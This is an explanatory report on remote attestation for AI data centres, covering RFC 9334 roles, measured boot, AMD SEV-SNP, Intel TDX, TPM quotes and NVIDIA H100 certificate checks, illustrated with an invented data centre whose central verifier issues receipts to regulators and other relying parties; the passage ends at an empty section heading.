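# Remote attestation of AI hardware through a central verifier whose receipts name the checking code

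## Who proves what to whom in remote attestation

In remote attestation, a machine gives a distant party signed information about its hardware and software. The distant party uses it to decide whether to connect, release a secret or believe a claim. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank's server that refuses to deal with any system not known to be in a good state. The document, RFC 9334, comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It is informational and non-binding, but cloud providers such as Google use its vocabulary.

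An AI data centre contains servers and accelerators, the specialised chips (mostly GPUs) that run large models. Suppose the operator says that its accelerators ran only an approved model last night, and a regulator in another country wants evidence. The regulator can't have the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves, because the developer guards them as a trade secret. It can't read the traffic either, because that belongs to the customers. Visiting the building would be of limited help, because a rack of chips looks much the same whatever it is computing.

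*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a way to test a model that the auditor never sees, because regulators often lack direct access to a model or dataset for reasons of privacy or competition. States face the same problem with each other. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest that governments may need to check that others deploy powerful models widely only after evaluating the risks to international security. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether its members can check one another's compliance. According to the same report, existing hardware would be enough for some agreements, while others would need major investment in new infrastructure.

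### From a hash to a confidential VM

The operator first needs a way to name a model without revealing it. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash or digest. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 256 bits. Changing a single bit of the input produces a radically different digest, according to IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function*. It is computationally infeasible to find an input that matches a digest fixed in advance, or to find two inputs with the same digest. *Cryptographic hash function*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, lists these as the two properties an approved function should have. The operator can therefore hand over the hash of the approved weights and keep the weights private. In attestation, a measurement is a hash of code or configuration that something other than that code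 has recorded.

A hash alone doesn't show what ran, because the operator could copy the right string into an email. The regulator needs the string from a source that the operator can't impersonate, and a digital signature makes this possible. The signer uses a private key to compute a signature over a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed exactly that message. NIST's *digital signature* notes that signatures protect authenticity and integrity but don't keep the message secret.

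Anybody can generate a key pair and label it "accelerator", so the regulator also has to know whose key it is looking at. A certificate is a signed statement that binds a public key to an identity. Certificates form chains. The chip maker's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, which signs a certificate for the key in one particular chip. Whoever checks the chain follows it up to a trust anchor, a key they already hold and have decided to accept. Birkholz and colleagues make the checking party responsible for the entire path, including checking whether the issuer has revoked any certificate on it.

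A correctly signed report may still be old. An operator could save a report made while the software was in order, change the software, and then send the saved report. To prevent this, the challenger sends a nonce, a fresh random number, and the device includes it in what it signs. If the right nonce comes back, the device must have signed after the challenger chose the number. The nonce does not show how old the measurement in the report is. A chip may have measured its firmware at start-up three weeks ago and kept the hash in a register ever since.

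All this assumes that the operator can't get at the private key. If ordinary software on the server held it, an administrator could copy it and sign any claim that would satisfy the regulator. Makers therefore build the key, and the small amount of code that uses it, into a part of the hardware that the machine's other software cannot alter. This protected part is called a hardware root of trust. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* divides its work into starting the measurements, storing them in shielded registers, and signing them. No lower layer measures a root of trust, so a flaw in it undermines everything above it. NIST's *roots of trust* states that these components must be secure by design because they are inherently trusted.

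A root of trust can report which program started, but the operator might still interfere with the program, or read its data, while it runs. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes how an encryption engine encrypts data before it goes into memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it, which protects the data even if an attacker has taken over the operating system. Phones already use TEEs to handle biometric log-ins and guard keys, according to *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026). The main rival to TEEs for proving facts about a model is the zero-knowledge proof, which establishes mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its secret inputs. The same paper calls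 zero-knowledge proofs prohibitive and TEEs the computationally efficient alternative. However, anyone relying on a TEE must trust the chip and its maker.

A confidential VM is a TEE that covers a whole virtual machine. A virtual machine is a complete computer in software, and one physical server usually runs several under a control program called the hypervisor. Normally, whoever controls the hypervisor can read a virtual machine's memory. In a confidential VM, the processor encrypts that memory and blocks the hypervisor's access to it. The processor can also produce a quote, which is a report on the VM signed with a key that chains to the processor's maker. The operator in the example could load the weights and the customers' prompts into such a VM and send the regulator only hashes and signatures.

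These parts arrived over about twenty years. The first to be widely deployed was the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores and signs measurements of a computer's start-up. The first version in use dates from 2003, laptops with a built-in TPM went on sale in 2006, and the current generation, TPM 2.0, followed in 2014. A TPM can report what started but does not shield a running program from the machine's owner. Intel's SGX, from 2015, could isolate part of one application. AMD extended isolation with attestation to whole virtual machines (VMs) in 2021 with SEV-SNP, and Intel did the same in 2023 with TDX. Nvidia brought confidential computing to an accelerator, the H100, in 2022. By 2026 the industry had begun to discuss more than single VMs, and the Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (2026) describes a shift from "confidential VMs"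 to "confidential systems".

The tools are still incomplete for AI governance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers Nvidia's H100 implementation the most relevant because the TEE sits on the accelerator itself, but judges that governance-grade use on accelerators still requires research and development. *Beyond Training* (2026), published in September, found that Vertex AI and Bedrock, the main services through which Google and Amazon sell access to models, did not offer TEE-protected inference through their APIs, although both companies sell TEEs for general computing. Customers of those services could not have obtained the kind of evidence the regulator wants.

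### The roles in RFC 9334

Birkholz and colleagues define each role by what it consumes and what it produces.

| Role | Usually | Consumes | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attester | a device or virtual machine | none of the messages listed here | evidence |
| Endorser | the device's maker | none | endorsements |
| Reference value provider | the maker of the device or software | none | reference values |
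| Verifier | a separate service | evidence, endorsements, reference values, an appraisal policy | attestation results |
| Relying party | whoever has a decision to make | attestation results, a policy of its own | none; it acts |

Evidence is the set of signed claims that an attester makes about itself, before anyone has judged them. An endorsement is a statement that the attester can report truthfully, typically a maker's certificate for a public key whose private half exists only inside the chip. A reference value is a known-good value to compare with the evidence, though the match need not be exact. A policy might accept any firmware version within a range, or any hash on a list. The verifier's owner supplies its appraisal policy, the rules by which it judges evidence, so a verdict of "compliant" depends on those rules as well as on the machine. The relying party's owner likewise supplies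 a policy for the relying party.

The attestation result can be a yes or no, or a set of claims for the relying party to evaluate. In the design this report covers, the verifier is a central node that collects evidence from many devices, and its signed attestation result is called a receipt.

One party can hold several roles. A chip maker is often both endorser and reference value provider, and a regulator that appraises the raw evidence itself is both verifier and relying party. Writers on AI policy do not always use the IETF's terms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls the regulator the "verifier" wherever a developer demonstrates something to it. Under RFC 9334, a regulator that only reads a receipt is a relying party, and the verifier is whatever appraised the evidence and signed the receipt.

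### An invented data centre

Later sections also use the following invented example. A data centre has two servers, A and B. Each has eight accelerators, A1 to A8 and B1 to B8, and runs one confidential VM that serves a language model. A central node runs in its own confidential VM on a separate machine. An independent auditor has written a checker, a program that decides whether a given claim holds, and has loaded it into the central node. The claim is the one the operator made at the beginning of this section, that last night the sixteen accelerators ran only the approved model.

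Five relying parties want to know whether that is so:

- the developer that owns the weights
- a hospital that sends patient records to the model
- the regulator in the data centre's own country
- an insurer
- an agency of a foreign government, under an agreement between the two states

There are twenty attesters: two hosts, two confidential VMs and sixteen accelerators. The processor and accelerator makers act as endorsers and also supply reference values for firmware. The developer supplies the hash of the approved model.

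If each of the five relying parties appraised everything itself, there would be a hundred appraisals, and each party would need up-to-date certificates and reference values from every maker. With the central node, there are twenty appraisals, and each relying party checks a receipt. Birkholz and colleagues note more generally that evidence tends to be specific to a device and its vendor, whereas a result can be vendor-neutral, and that the relying party needs a trust relationship with only one entity. However, this arrangement concentrates a good deal of power in the node.

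The claim also covers a whole night, while each piece of evidence describes a device as some component measured it at some moment. Twenty good reports at nine in the morning do not establish what the devices were running at three. The auditor's checker can determine that only if the devices recorded enough to show it, and signing the receipt does not replace a missing record.

### Passport or background check

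RFC 9334 describes two ways a verdict can reach a relying party. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed result and presents that result to the relying party. Similarly, a passport office examines a traveller's birth certificate, and the border guard looks only at the passport. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it unread to a verifier and waits for the answer, as an employer might contact an applicant's former university.

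A central node that issues receipts follows the passport model. The devices send evidence to the node, the node signs a receipt, and the same receipt can go to all five relying parties. This differs from the standard model only in who delivers the receipt. Because the receipt covers twenty attesters together, the operator or the node delivers it instead of any single accelerator.

The choice of model affects who sees the evidence. Evidence can reveal a lot about a machine, including weak firmware that would help an attacker, and under the background-check model every relying party may handle it. The operator in the example might accept that for its own regulator, but probably not for the foreign agency. With receipts, only the node needs the raw evidence.

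According to Google Cloud, the background-check model lets each relying party choose its verifier and decide what evidence it requires, while the passport model requires the attester and the relying party to agree on a verifier. Agreeing on one may be a formality for the hospital, but two governments that suspect each other could find it the hardest part of the arrangement.

A receipt that the central node signed at nine o'clock does not cover a change made at ten, so a relying party should limit how old a receipt it will accept, or the node should put an expiry time in it. If the central node fails or cannot be reached, relying parties in the passport model can keep using old receipts until they expire, but nobody can get a new one.

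### Genuine, acceptable, and according to whom

A valid receipt combines answers to three separate questions, though it is easy to read as the single fact that the hardware passed its checks. Any one of the answers can be wrong while the other two are right.

The certificate chain and the signature show whether the device is genuine. Suppose the operator writes a program that imitates accelerator A3 and reports the correct firmware hashes. The program has to sign its report with a key the maker never certified, so the chain fails despite the correct hashes.

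To decide whether the device's state is acceptable, the verifier compares measurements with reference values under its policy. The real A3, with last year's vulnerable firmware, should fail this comparison even though its certificate chain is valid. What counts as acceptable also depends on the purpose. Birkholz and colleagues mention a company that wants only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. Similarly, sixteen genuine accelerators with approved firmware in some other building would pass a policy based only on maker and firmware. If the claim is about this data centre, the policy needs to include the keys of these particular chips.

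The signature on a receipt identifies the key that signed it, and the relying party accepts the receipt because it holds the central node's key as a trust anchor. This assumes, as Birkholz and colleagues state, that nobody has compromised the verifier since the relying party obtained the key. A careless or dishonest owner could also give the node a policy that approves everything, and the signatures on its receipts would still verify. The maker's certificates don't help, because they concern the accelerators. The relying party needs evidence about the node, which can act as an attester itself, and about the checker, whose hash can go into the receipt.

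Even with that evidence, the relying party must still decide whether to trust the other system. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of that system, from trust, a decision someone makes about it. The insurer and the foreign agency could read the same receipt, agree on every hash in it, and reasonably decide differently about whether this node's verdict is good enough for them.

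## How a host and its confidential VM prove what they booted

The invented data centre has two hosts and two confidential VMs among its twenty attesters, and each of these four must report which software it started. The report must be trustworthy even when some of that software is malicious, so it can't rely on programs to identify themselves. The usual solution is measured boot, in which each program hashes the next one before starting it.

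### Extending a register

A server starts in stages. Firmware runs first and loads a boot loader, which loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. Under measured boot, each stage hashes the next, sends the digest to a register in protected hardware, and only then hands over control. A TPM has a set of these registers, called platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only extend the register, and the TPM then computes

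`new = H(old || digest)`

where H is a hash function and || joins two strings end to end. The register starts from a known value, usually zero, when the machine resets. With firmware F, boot loader L and kernel K, the three steps are:

`r1 = H(0 || H(F))`
`r2 = H(r1 || H(L))`
`r3 = H(r2 || H(K))`

Small numbers make it easier to see what the final value depends on. This example replaces the hash function with a toy rule that multiplies the old value by 7, adds the digest, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. The digests of F, L and K are 12, 30 and 7.

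| What the machine recorded | Register after each step |
|---|---|
| F, then L, then K | 12, 13, 98 |
| F, then K, then L | 12, 91, 61 |
| F, then K, with L left out | 12, 91 |

A verifier that expects 98 would detect both the wrong order and the omission. But under the toy rule, an attacker who left out the loader and got 91 could work out that one more extension, with 67, brings the register to 98. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a feasible way to find such a digest. Software can't undo an extension either, because only a reset returns the register to its starting value.

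A malicious loader could extend the register with the approved kernel's hash and then start a different kernel. But the firmware recorded the loader's own hash before running it, so the register's final value would still be wrong. The same reasoning applies to each earlier stage, back to the first code that runs, which is the root of trust.

The final value doesn't reveal which digests went into it, so the machine also keeps an event log, an ordinary file that lists them in order. The verifier repeats the extensions from the log and compares the result with the signed register. Nobody has to protect the log, because repeating the extensions from an altered log wouldn't produce the signed value. The log also lets a policy accept any approved loader with any approved kernel, without a separate reference value for every combination.

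Measured boot only records what started. Secure boot, which many servers also use, checks a signature on each stage and stops the boot if a signature is wrong. Wisehart (2026), in *Remote Attestation*, points out that measurement can catch a malicious driver with a valid signature, which secure boot would let through. Measurement does not stop the driver from running, so someone else has to act on the result, such as by denying the machine a certificate for the internal network.

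### What AMD measures at launch

The host's operator controls the host's firmware and hypervisor, so a confidential VM needs something else to measure it. On AMD's chips this is the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same die with its own firmware. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) sets out the procedure. The hypervisor hands over the VM's initial memory page by page. For each 4-kilobyte page, the firmware builds a record containing:

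- the launch digest so far
- the SHA-384 hash of the page's contents
- the page's address inside the VM
- the page's type and access permissions

The SHA-384 hash of this record becomes the new launch digest. This is the same chaining as in a PCR, but with more inputs, so loading the same code at another address or in another order changes the digest. The firmware treats a 2-megabyte page from the hypervisor as 512 pages of 4 kilobytes each, so page size doesn't affect the digest.

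The firmware leaves the contents of some pages out of the digest. One holds random keys for talking to the Secure Processor, and including them would give every launch a different digest. Another lists processor features as the hypervisor describes them, and the firmware checks those values for insecure settings instead of hashing them. The hypervisor can also mark a page as unmeasured, but the page's type and address still enter the digest, so marking the kernel's pages this way would change the result.

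*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) lists what the digest covers when the VM boots a kernel directly: the virtual firmware, the kernel, its command line, the initial ramdisk (a small file system the kernel uses while starting) and the initial state of the virtual processors. The digest doesn't cover disks the VM mounts later, code it downloads, or anything that changes while it runs.

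AMD's report has no register that the VM can extend after launch. To record later events, the VM can use a virtual TPM, which is software that imitates a TPM, or put the hash of a longer statement in the report data. A virtual TPM is only as trustworthy as the party that runs it. Asad and colleagues describe one option, a small module inside the VM that runs at a higher hardware privilege than the VM's operating system. The launch digest covers the module, and a compromised kernel can't read or change the module's memory.

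In Google's cloud, by contrast, Google manages the virtual TPM. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, it reports on the boot loader and kernel, while the AMD report covers the hardware and firmware environment. A relying party that doesn't trust Google as operator would have hardware-signed evidence about the firmware, but would depend on Google's software for evidence about the kernel.

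AMD also lets a VM's owner stop the wrong image before it runs. The owner can sign an identity block containing the expected launch digest and policy, which the hypervisor supplies at launch. If the computed digest differs, the launch fails. Later reports contain a hash of the owner's public key, so a verifier can accept any image the owner has signed without listing every digest, though the verifier then relies on the owner's judgement about what to sign.

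### How AMD signs the report

A running VM requests its report through an encrypted channel to the Secure Processor. The hypervisor carries the messages and can drop them, but it cannot read them or alter them undetected. The host can also request a report about the VM through a command AMD added in 2024. The firmware marks such a report as coming from the host and fills the report data with zeros. A genuine signature over the right launch digest therefore doesn't prove that the VM itself asked for the report, so the verifier has to look for its nonce in the report data.

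The report is 1,184 bytes long, and the signature covers the first 672. The usual signing key is the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which the chip derives from secrets unique to it and from the versions of its firmware. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key for each processor family, and the intermediate key signs the VCEK's certificate. Asad and colleagues advise verifiers to keep their own copy of the root key rather than download it each time, because an attacker on the network could substitute a false one during the download.

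A cloud provider that doesn't want to reveal which chip a customer uses can sign with a different key, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), which AMD derives from a seed it keeps for that provider. The VLEK's certificate shows that the chip is a genuine AMD part but doesn't identify it, which would be a problem for the regulator's claim about two particular servers. The hypervisor can also disable use of the chip key. The firmware then fills the signature field with zeros, and a verifier has to reject the report.

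### What Intel measures at launch and afterwards

Intel splits the record of what booted into two parts. Intel's TDX module, software that runs in a protected processor mode, builds the VM and computes a launch measurement called MRTD. Intel (2025) defines MRTD as a SHA-384 digest of the build process. Adding a page to the VM adds its address to the digest, and a second operation adds the page's contents, 256 bytes at a time. The loader can skip the second operation for a page that the VM's own code will wipe before use. MRTD cannot change once the build is complete.

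There are also four run-time measurement registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3. They start at zero, and software inside the VM extends them by the rule

`RTMR[i] = SHA384(RTMR[i] || x)`

which is the TPM's rule again. On Google's TDX machines, MRTD covers the virtual firmware and the RTMRs cover the rest of the boot chain. Users can extend RTMR3 with measurements of their own programs. A policy that compared only MRTD with a reference value would therefore leave the kernel unchecked, although with AMD's direct boot a single launch digest covers both. The auditor can't copy a policy from one maker's machines to the other's by just changing the expected hash.

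Intel's report also reaches its signature by a longer route:

1. The VM asks the TDX module for a report and supplies 64 bytes of report data.
2. The processor adds an authentication code, using a secret key that only the processor can reach. Only the same machine can check this code, so the report is of no use to a distant verifier yet.
3. The VM passes the report through the host to a quoting enclave, a small isolated program that runs outside the VM.
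4. The enclave uses a processor instruction to check the code and then signs the report's contents. The result is the quote.

The quoting enclave typically generates its signing key at random when it first starts. A second enclave certifies that key with its own key, which Intel has certified, so the chain of trust runs from Intel through the second enclave and the quoting enclave to the quote. On some platforms, a security engine certifies the key instead, and a dedicated VM can produce the quote.

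Step 4 can fail without any tampering. If the operator updates the TDX module or the processor's microcode between the report and the check, the secret key changes and the code no longer matches. Moving the VM to another machine has the same effect. Intel recommends retrying with a fresh report perhaps three to five times, so a central node shouldn't treat one failure as proof of tampering.

| What the verifier wants to know | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
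|---|---|---|
| Initial contents of the VM | MEASUREMENT | MRTD |
| Later stages and events | no field | RTMR0 to RTMR3 |
| Data from inside the VM | REPORT_DATA | REPORTDATA |
| Values the host set at launch | HOST_DATA | MRCONFIGID, MROWNER, MROWNERCONFIG |
| Security settings | POLICY | ATTRIBUTES |
| Firmware security versions | four version fields | versions of the processor and TDX module |
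| Other VMs with powers over this one | REPORT_ID_MA | SERVTD_HASH |
| Signing key | VCEK or VLEK | key of the quoting enclave or quoting VM |

Two of these rows are easy to neglect. AMD's policy field contains a debugging bit, and if it is set, the hypervisor may ask the firmware to decrypt the VM's memory. The operator could then read the hospital's patient records even though the launch digest still matched. The row on other VMs covers helpers, such as the agent that moves a VM between machines. AMD counts this agent as part of what the VM's security depends on, and advises third parties to verify the agent's report too. On Intel, the host can attach a service VM without the target's approval, and the service VM may read or write some of the target's control data. Intel's report includes a hash that shows the attachment.

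### Why a genuine chip can fail

A verifier rejects a genuine chip with outdated firmware, like A3 in the earlier example, by setting a minimum security version number, a counter that the firmware carries. Suppose a flaw affects AMD's SEV-SNP firmware below version 23, and server B still runs version 22. The central node's policy should then require at least version 23, because somebody could have used the flaw to bypass the isolation that the report describes.

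AMD packs several of these version numbers into one 64-bit value, covering the Secure Processor's boot loader, its operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the processor's microcode. The newest processor family in AMD's specification has a fifth component and a different layout, so a verifier needs the family to read the value. Because the VCEK depends on the version numbers, an update gives the chip a new signing key and certificate. Firmware can derive the keys for its own version and older ones but not newer ones, so Server B can't produce a signature that matches a certificate for version 23.

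The report gives this value four times:

- the current value, for the firmware that is running now
- the reported value, which goes into the signing key
- the committed value, below which the machine cannot roll back
- the launch value, for the firmware that was running when the VM started

The hypervisor can hold the reported value back after an update to give customers time to fetch new certificates. AMD also lets the operator install firmware on trial and then return to the committed version. Trial firmware never signs with a key for a version above the committed one, so requiring a minimum reported value also protects against a rollback just after the report.

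Verifiers sometimes get these checks wrong. Before Meta launched its system for running AI on WhatsApp messages inside confidential VMs, the security firm Trail of Bits audited it and found that the system did not compare the version in AMD's report with the version in the VCEK certificate (*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, 2026). Without that comparison, an attacker who had extracted a key from old, flawed firmware could write a newer version number into a forged report and go undetected. The signature would verify, and only the certificate would show the old version.

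Requiring a minimum firmware version doesn't protect against every flaw. Asad and colleagues describe a software-only attack that extracted the VCEK seed from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors, code-named Milan. The seed let the researchers forge reports for any firmware version. AMD patched the vulnerability they used, but anyone who already has a chip's seed can still forge reports with newer version numbers. A cautious policy could exclude all Milan chips, or at least those an attacker may have controlled before the patch.

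A recent version number doesn't always mean that a particular defence is active, so version 5, the newest report format that Asad and colleagues describe, adds one field listing the mitigations active when the VM started and another listing those active now. Intel's TDX reports similarly include the TDX module's security version both at the VM's creation and at the time of the report. Updating the processor's microcode under TDX requires restarting the machine, so when an urgent fix is released, an operator may have to choose between interrupting the service and failing appraisal.

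### What the host's TPM adds

A confidential VM's quote covers the processor, its firmware and, on AMD, a few platform settings. It doesn't cover the hypervisor or the host's operating system, because the design protects the VM regardless of what those programs do. That may be enough for the hospital, which mainly wants to keep its records private.

The confidential VM's launch measurement isn't enough to support the claim about the sixteen accelerators, because that claim covers everything the two servers did. The host's software decides which VM gets which accelerator. For part of the night, it could move A5 to A8 from the confidential VM to a second VM running another model, and the first VM's launch measurement would stay the same. A quote from the host's TPM can show which firmware, kernel and initial image the host booted, so a policy can require a hypervisor that doesn't allow accelerators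 to be reassigned this way.

The TPM's keys work differently from AMD's. The manufacturer gives each TPM an endorsement key and a certificate for it. This key can decrypt but not sign. The TPM then creates an attestation key, which can sign quotes of its PCRs but not arbitrary messages. Without that restriction, software on the host could write a false list of PCR values and have the TPM sign it. To check that both keys belong to the same TPM, the verifier encrypts a fresh secret with the public endorsement key and names the attestation key in the same challenge. The TPM releases the secret only if it holds both private keys.

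The TPM can also seal a secret, such as the key to the host's disk, so that it is available only when chosen PCRs have the right values. A host that boots altered software can't read its own disk. Wisehart notes that sealing complicates upgrades, because new firmware changes the measurements. The usual remedy is for a signing authority to approve the new values. If the operator is that authority, sealing protects the operator from intruders but doesn't protect the foreign agency from the operator.

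Wisehart calls measuring the whole boot process for every host in an organisation "a tremendous undertaking", because it affects how the organisation builds and distributes firmware, kernels and initial images. The work may be more manageable in an AI data centre if the hosts are nearly identical, but each update still needs new reference values.

The TPM's quote and the VM's quote are signed with different keys, and neither by itself shows that both came from the same machine. An operator could pair a TPM quote from a well-kept host with a VM quote from another machine, so the node needs a separate way to link them. The TPM's quote also records the host's boot, so it may not show changes an administrator makes to the hypervisor afterwards.

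### What can change after boot

Suppose an administrator logs in to the confidential VM on server A and runs a Python script that loads an unapproved model. The approved image included the Python interpreter but not the script. On an AMD machine, the launch digest stays the same because the firmware finished computing it before the VM started. On an Intel machine, MRTD also stays the same, and the RTMRs change only if a program in the VM records the script in them.

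The auditor could require an image with a small loader that hashes every script and model file and extends RTMR3 with the hash before opening the file. The image would have to offer no other way to run code, such as a remote login that bypasses the loader. The nine o'clock quote would then contain evidence of which files the loader had opened overnight. Nobody could have removed the unapproved model's digest from the register, and replaying a log that omitted the digest wouldn't reproduce the signed value.

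Restarting the VM would clear the register, so the verifier also has to establish that the VM ran without interruption. The register would have to be in a virtual TPM, but AMD's reports help show that the VM kept running. The firmware gives each VM instance a random report ID that lasts as long as the instance does. If the evening and morning reports have the same ID, they came from the same instance.

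Whether changing a configuration file alters a measurement depends on where the file is. If it is in the initial ramdisk, AMD's launch digest changes under direct boot. If the VM reads it later from an ordinary disk, no measurement changes unless a program measures the file. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes how WhatsApp's system loaded configuration files containing environment variables after taking the measurement. Environment variables are named settings that programs read when they start, and on Linux one of them can make a program load an extra library. According to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp Private Inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws*, malicious code could have run inside the VM without invalidating its attestation.

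The audit found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. One issue concerned ACPI tables, which describe a machine's hardware to its operating system. The hypervisor supplied these tables and the attestation did not cover them, so a malicious hypervisor could insert its own. The tables can change what the approved code does, yet they come from a party that the design is supposed to exclude. The system must either measure any input of this kind before using it or strictly check it with code that is already in the measurement.

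In one design, the operator puts the configuration file's hash into a field that the host fills at launch, AMD's HOST_DATA or Intel's MRCONFIGID, and a program in the measured image won't start if the file doesn't match. The operator can still supply a different file with a different hash, but that hash appears in the signed report, where the verifier can compare it with the approved one. For larger amounts of data, the image's builder can use a read-only file system and put its top-level hash in the kernel's command line. The kernel checks each block as it reads it and returns an error if the block has changed.

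An exploited program is harder to detect. Suppose the approved model server has a memory-handling bug that lets an attacker take control of the running process by sending it a request. The program's file is unchanged and the attacker's instructions exist only in memory, so the launch digest, the RTMRs and the host's PCRs keep their values. A quote with a fresh nonce would still be genuine and match every reference value. The attacker might even request quotes from inside the VM, with report data they chose.

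The measured loader wouldn't reliably record a model swap by an attacker who controls the process. It would record the digest of any model opened through it, but the attacker could load another model directly into memory. The attacker couldn't erase entries the VM had recorded in the register before the attack.

Catching this attack requires a monitor that watches the VM while it runs. Wisehart leaves attacks after boot to such tools, but notes that measured boot can at least prove that the monitor was running at the start. On AMD's chips, the monitor could run at the higher privilege level that protects a virtual TPM, so an attacker who takes over the kernel can't switch it off. It could still miss an attack it doesn't recognise. A smaller program with fewer bugs lowers the risk. Regular restarts from a measured image remove an attacker who exists only in memory, but the same request would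 work again until someone fixes the bug.

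## How an accelerator proves its identity and firmware

The reports from the two hosts and their confidential VMs contain almost nothing about the sixteen accelerators, which do nearly all of the model's arithmetic. Each accelerator has its own processors, memory and firmware. A dishonest operator could fit an imitation device or install altered firmware without changing the launch measurement of the VM that uses it. Each accelerator therefore needs its own identity and report.

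NVIDIA's H100, of the Hopper generation, provides both, and the later Blackwell generation follows much the same procedure. NVIDIA's published overviews omit many technical details. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the design from NVIDIA's patents, the open parts of its software and experiments on a server with H100s.

A GPU can't protect a workload without a confidential VM, which establishes trust in the GPU and passes data to it (Intel, 2026). The VM also runs the driver, the software that controls the GPU and collects its report.

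### From power-on to a signing key

The host chooses whether a GPU starts in confidential mode. NVIDIA describes three settings for the H100: off, on, and a developer mode that disables security protections so that programmers can study performance. The choice takes effect when the GPU next resets, and its firmware wipes the memory and sets up a firewall against the host. The host might choose the wrong setting and lie about it, so the VM needs the GPU's report to confirm which setting is active.

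The GPU contains several small processors, which start in sequence. According to Gu and colleagues, the first is the Foundation Security Processor. Read-only code in the chip checks this processor's firmware, and on some boards a separate security chip checks it too. The Foundation Security Processor then checks the firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the GPU. NVIDIA ships this firmware with the driver, which passes it to the GPU at start-up. The GPU runs it only if NVIDIA has signed it.

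During manufacturing, NVIDIA burns a unique private key, the device identity key, into each chip's fuses. The GPU signs its reports with a second key, the attestation key, which it derives from a fused secret and measurements of certain firmware. The device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key. A change to that firmware gives the GPU a new attestation key, much as an update gives an AMD processor a new VCEK. The device identity stays the same, so a policy that accepts only the sixteen chips in this data centre should list their identity certificates rather than their attestation keys.

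NVIDIA's accounts differ on which processor produces the report. A company talk names the Foundation Security Processor, while the patents name SEC2. Gu and colleagues point out that this doesn't affect security, because anyone relying on the report has to trust both processors.

### Five certificates and a revocation check

The verifier first collects the certificates that connect the attestation key to NVIDIA.

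| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | Whose key signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | the GPU | the device's |
| Device identity | the GPU | the provisioner's |
| Provisioner | the driver | the model's |
| Model | the driver | the root's |
| Root | the driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy | its own |

"Model" here means the GPU model, not the language model. As with AMD's root key, the verifier uses its own copy of the root. Otherwise, a compromised driver could supply a false one.

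The verifier also queries NVIDIA's revocation service through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to check whether any of these certificates have been revoked. An attacker could send back a reply saved from before the revocation. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the checks behind a verdict, therefore includes a check that the reply contains the nonce from the verifier's request. If the revocation reason is "hold", the result also contains a warning, and the auditor should decide in advance how the central node treats it.

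Revocation matters more for an accelerator's certificate than for a website's, which soon expires anyway. In a sample result that Intel publishes, the GPU's certificate chain expires on 31 December 9999. If someone extracted accelerator A3's key, reports signed with it would verify until NVIDIA found out and revoked the certificate. NVIDIA also allows verification at sites with no network connection, but acknowledges that the local revocation data may be out of date. The foreign agency might prefer an offline verifier for its own security, and would then have to decide how old that data could be.

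### The request and the signed report

The verifier generates a nonce, which the driver passes to the GPU in a request for measurements. The GPU returns a signed report. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists a separate error for a nonce that doesn't match the one the verifier generated.

This exchange uses the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating a device, requesting its measurements and setting up an encrypted session with it. When the driver loads, it and the GPU perform a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret over a connection that others can read. They then derive keys from this secret for different kinds of traffic. Gu and colleagues list 44 such keys on an H100.

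These keys protect data on PCIe, the connection between the processor and the GPU, which the host can observe and interfere with. Encryption hides the data, an authentication tag reveals any alteration, and a counter at each end makes a replayed message fail. But the session protects only the connection, so it doesn't help if the driver inside the VM is malicious, because the driver has the keys. The attestation report has its own signature, so a verifier elsewhere can check it without taking part in the session.

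The report has 64 measurement records, each with a hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. Another block of data identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, which is firmware stored on the GPU board.

### Comparing the report with NVIDIA's manifests

The verifier uses those two versions to look up two reference integrity manifests, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS. A reference integrity manifest is a signed file in which NVIDIA lists the allowed values for the measurements. The verifier then:

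1. checks each manifest's format, certificate chain and signature, again with its own copy of the root certificate
2. checks that each manifest is for the version the GPU reported
3. checks that the two manifests don't both supply values for the same record
4. compares each measurement with the values the manifests allow

Suppose the manifest allows two hashes for record 9 and one for record 23. A3 can report either hash for record 9, but if it doesn't report the one allowed for record 23, the verifier rejects it, even if every other record matches. The GPU can run programs only after it passes and the VM's user switches it to a ready state.

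If A3 runs last year's vulnerable firmware, the verifier fetches last year's manifest, and the measurements match. A3 then passes unless NVIDIA has revoked the certificate that signed the old manifest. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes a service for checking whether a certificate has been revoked. The verifier's result lists both version numbers, so the central node's policy should set a minimum for each, as it does for AMD's firmware.

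### What a passing report establishes

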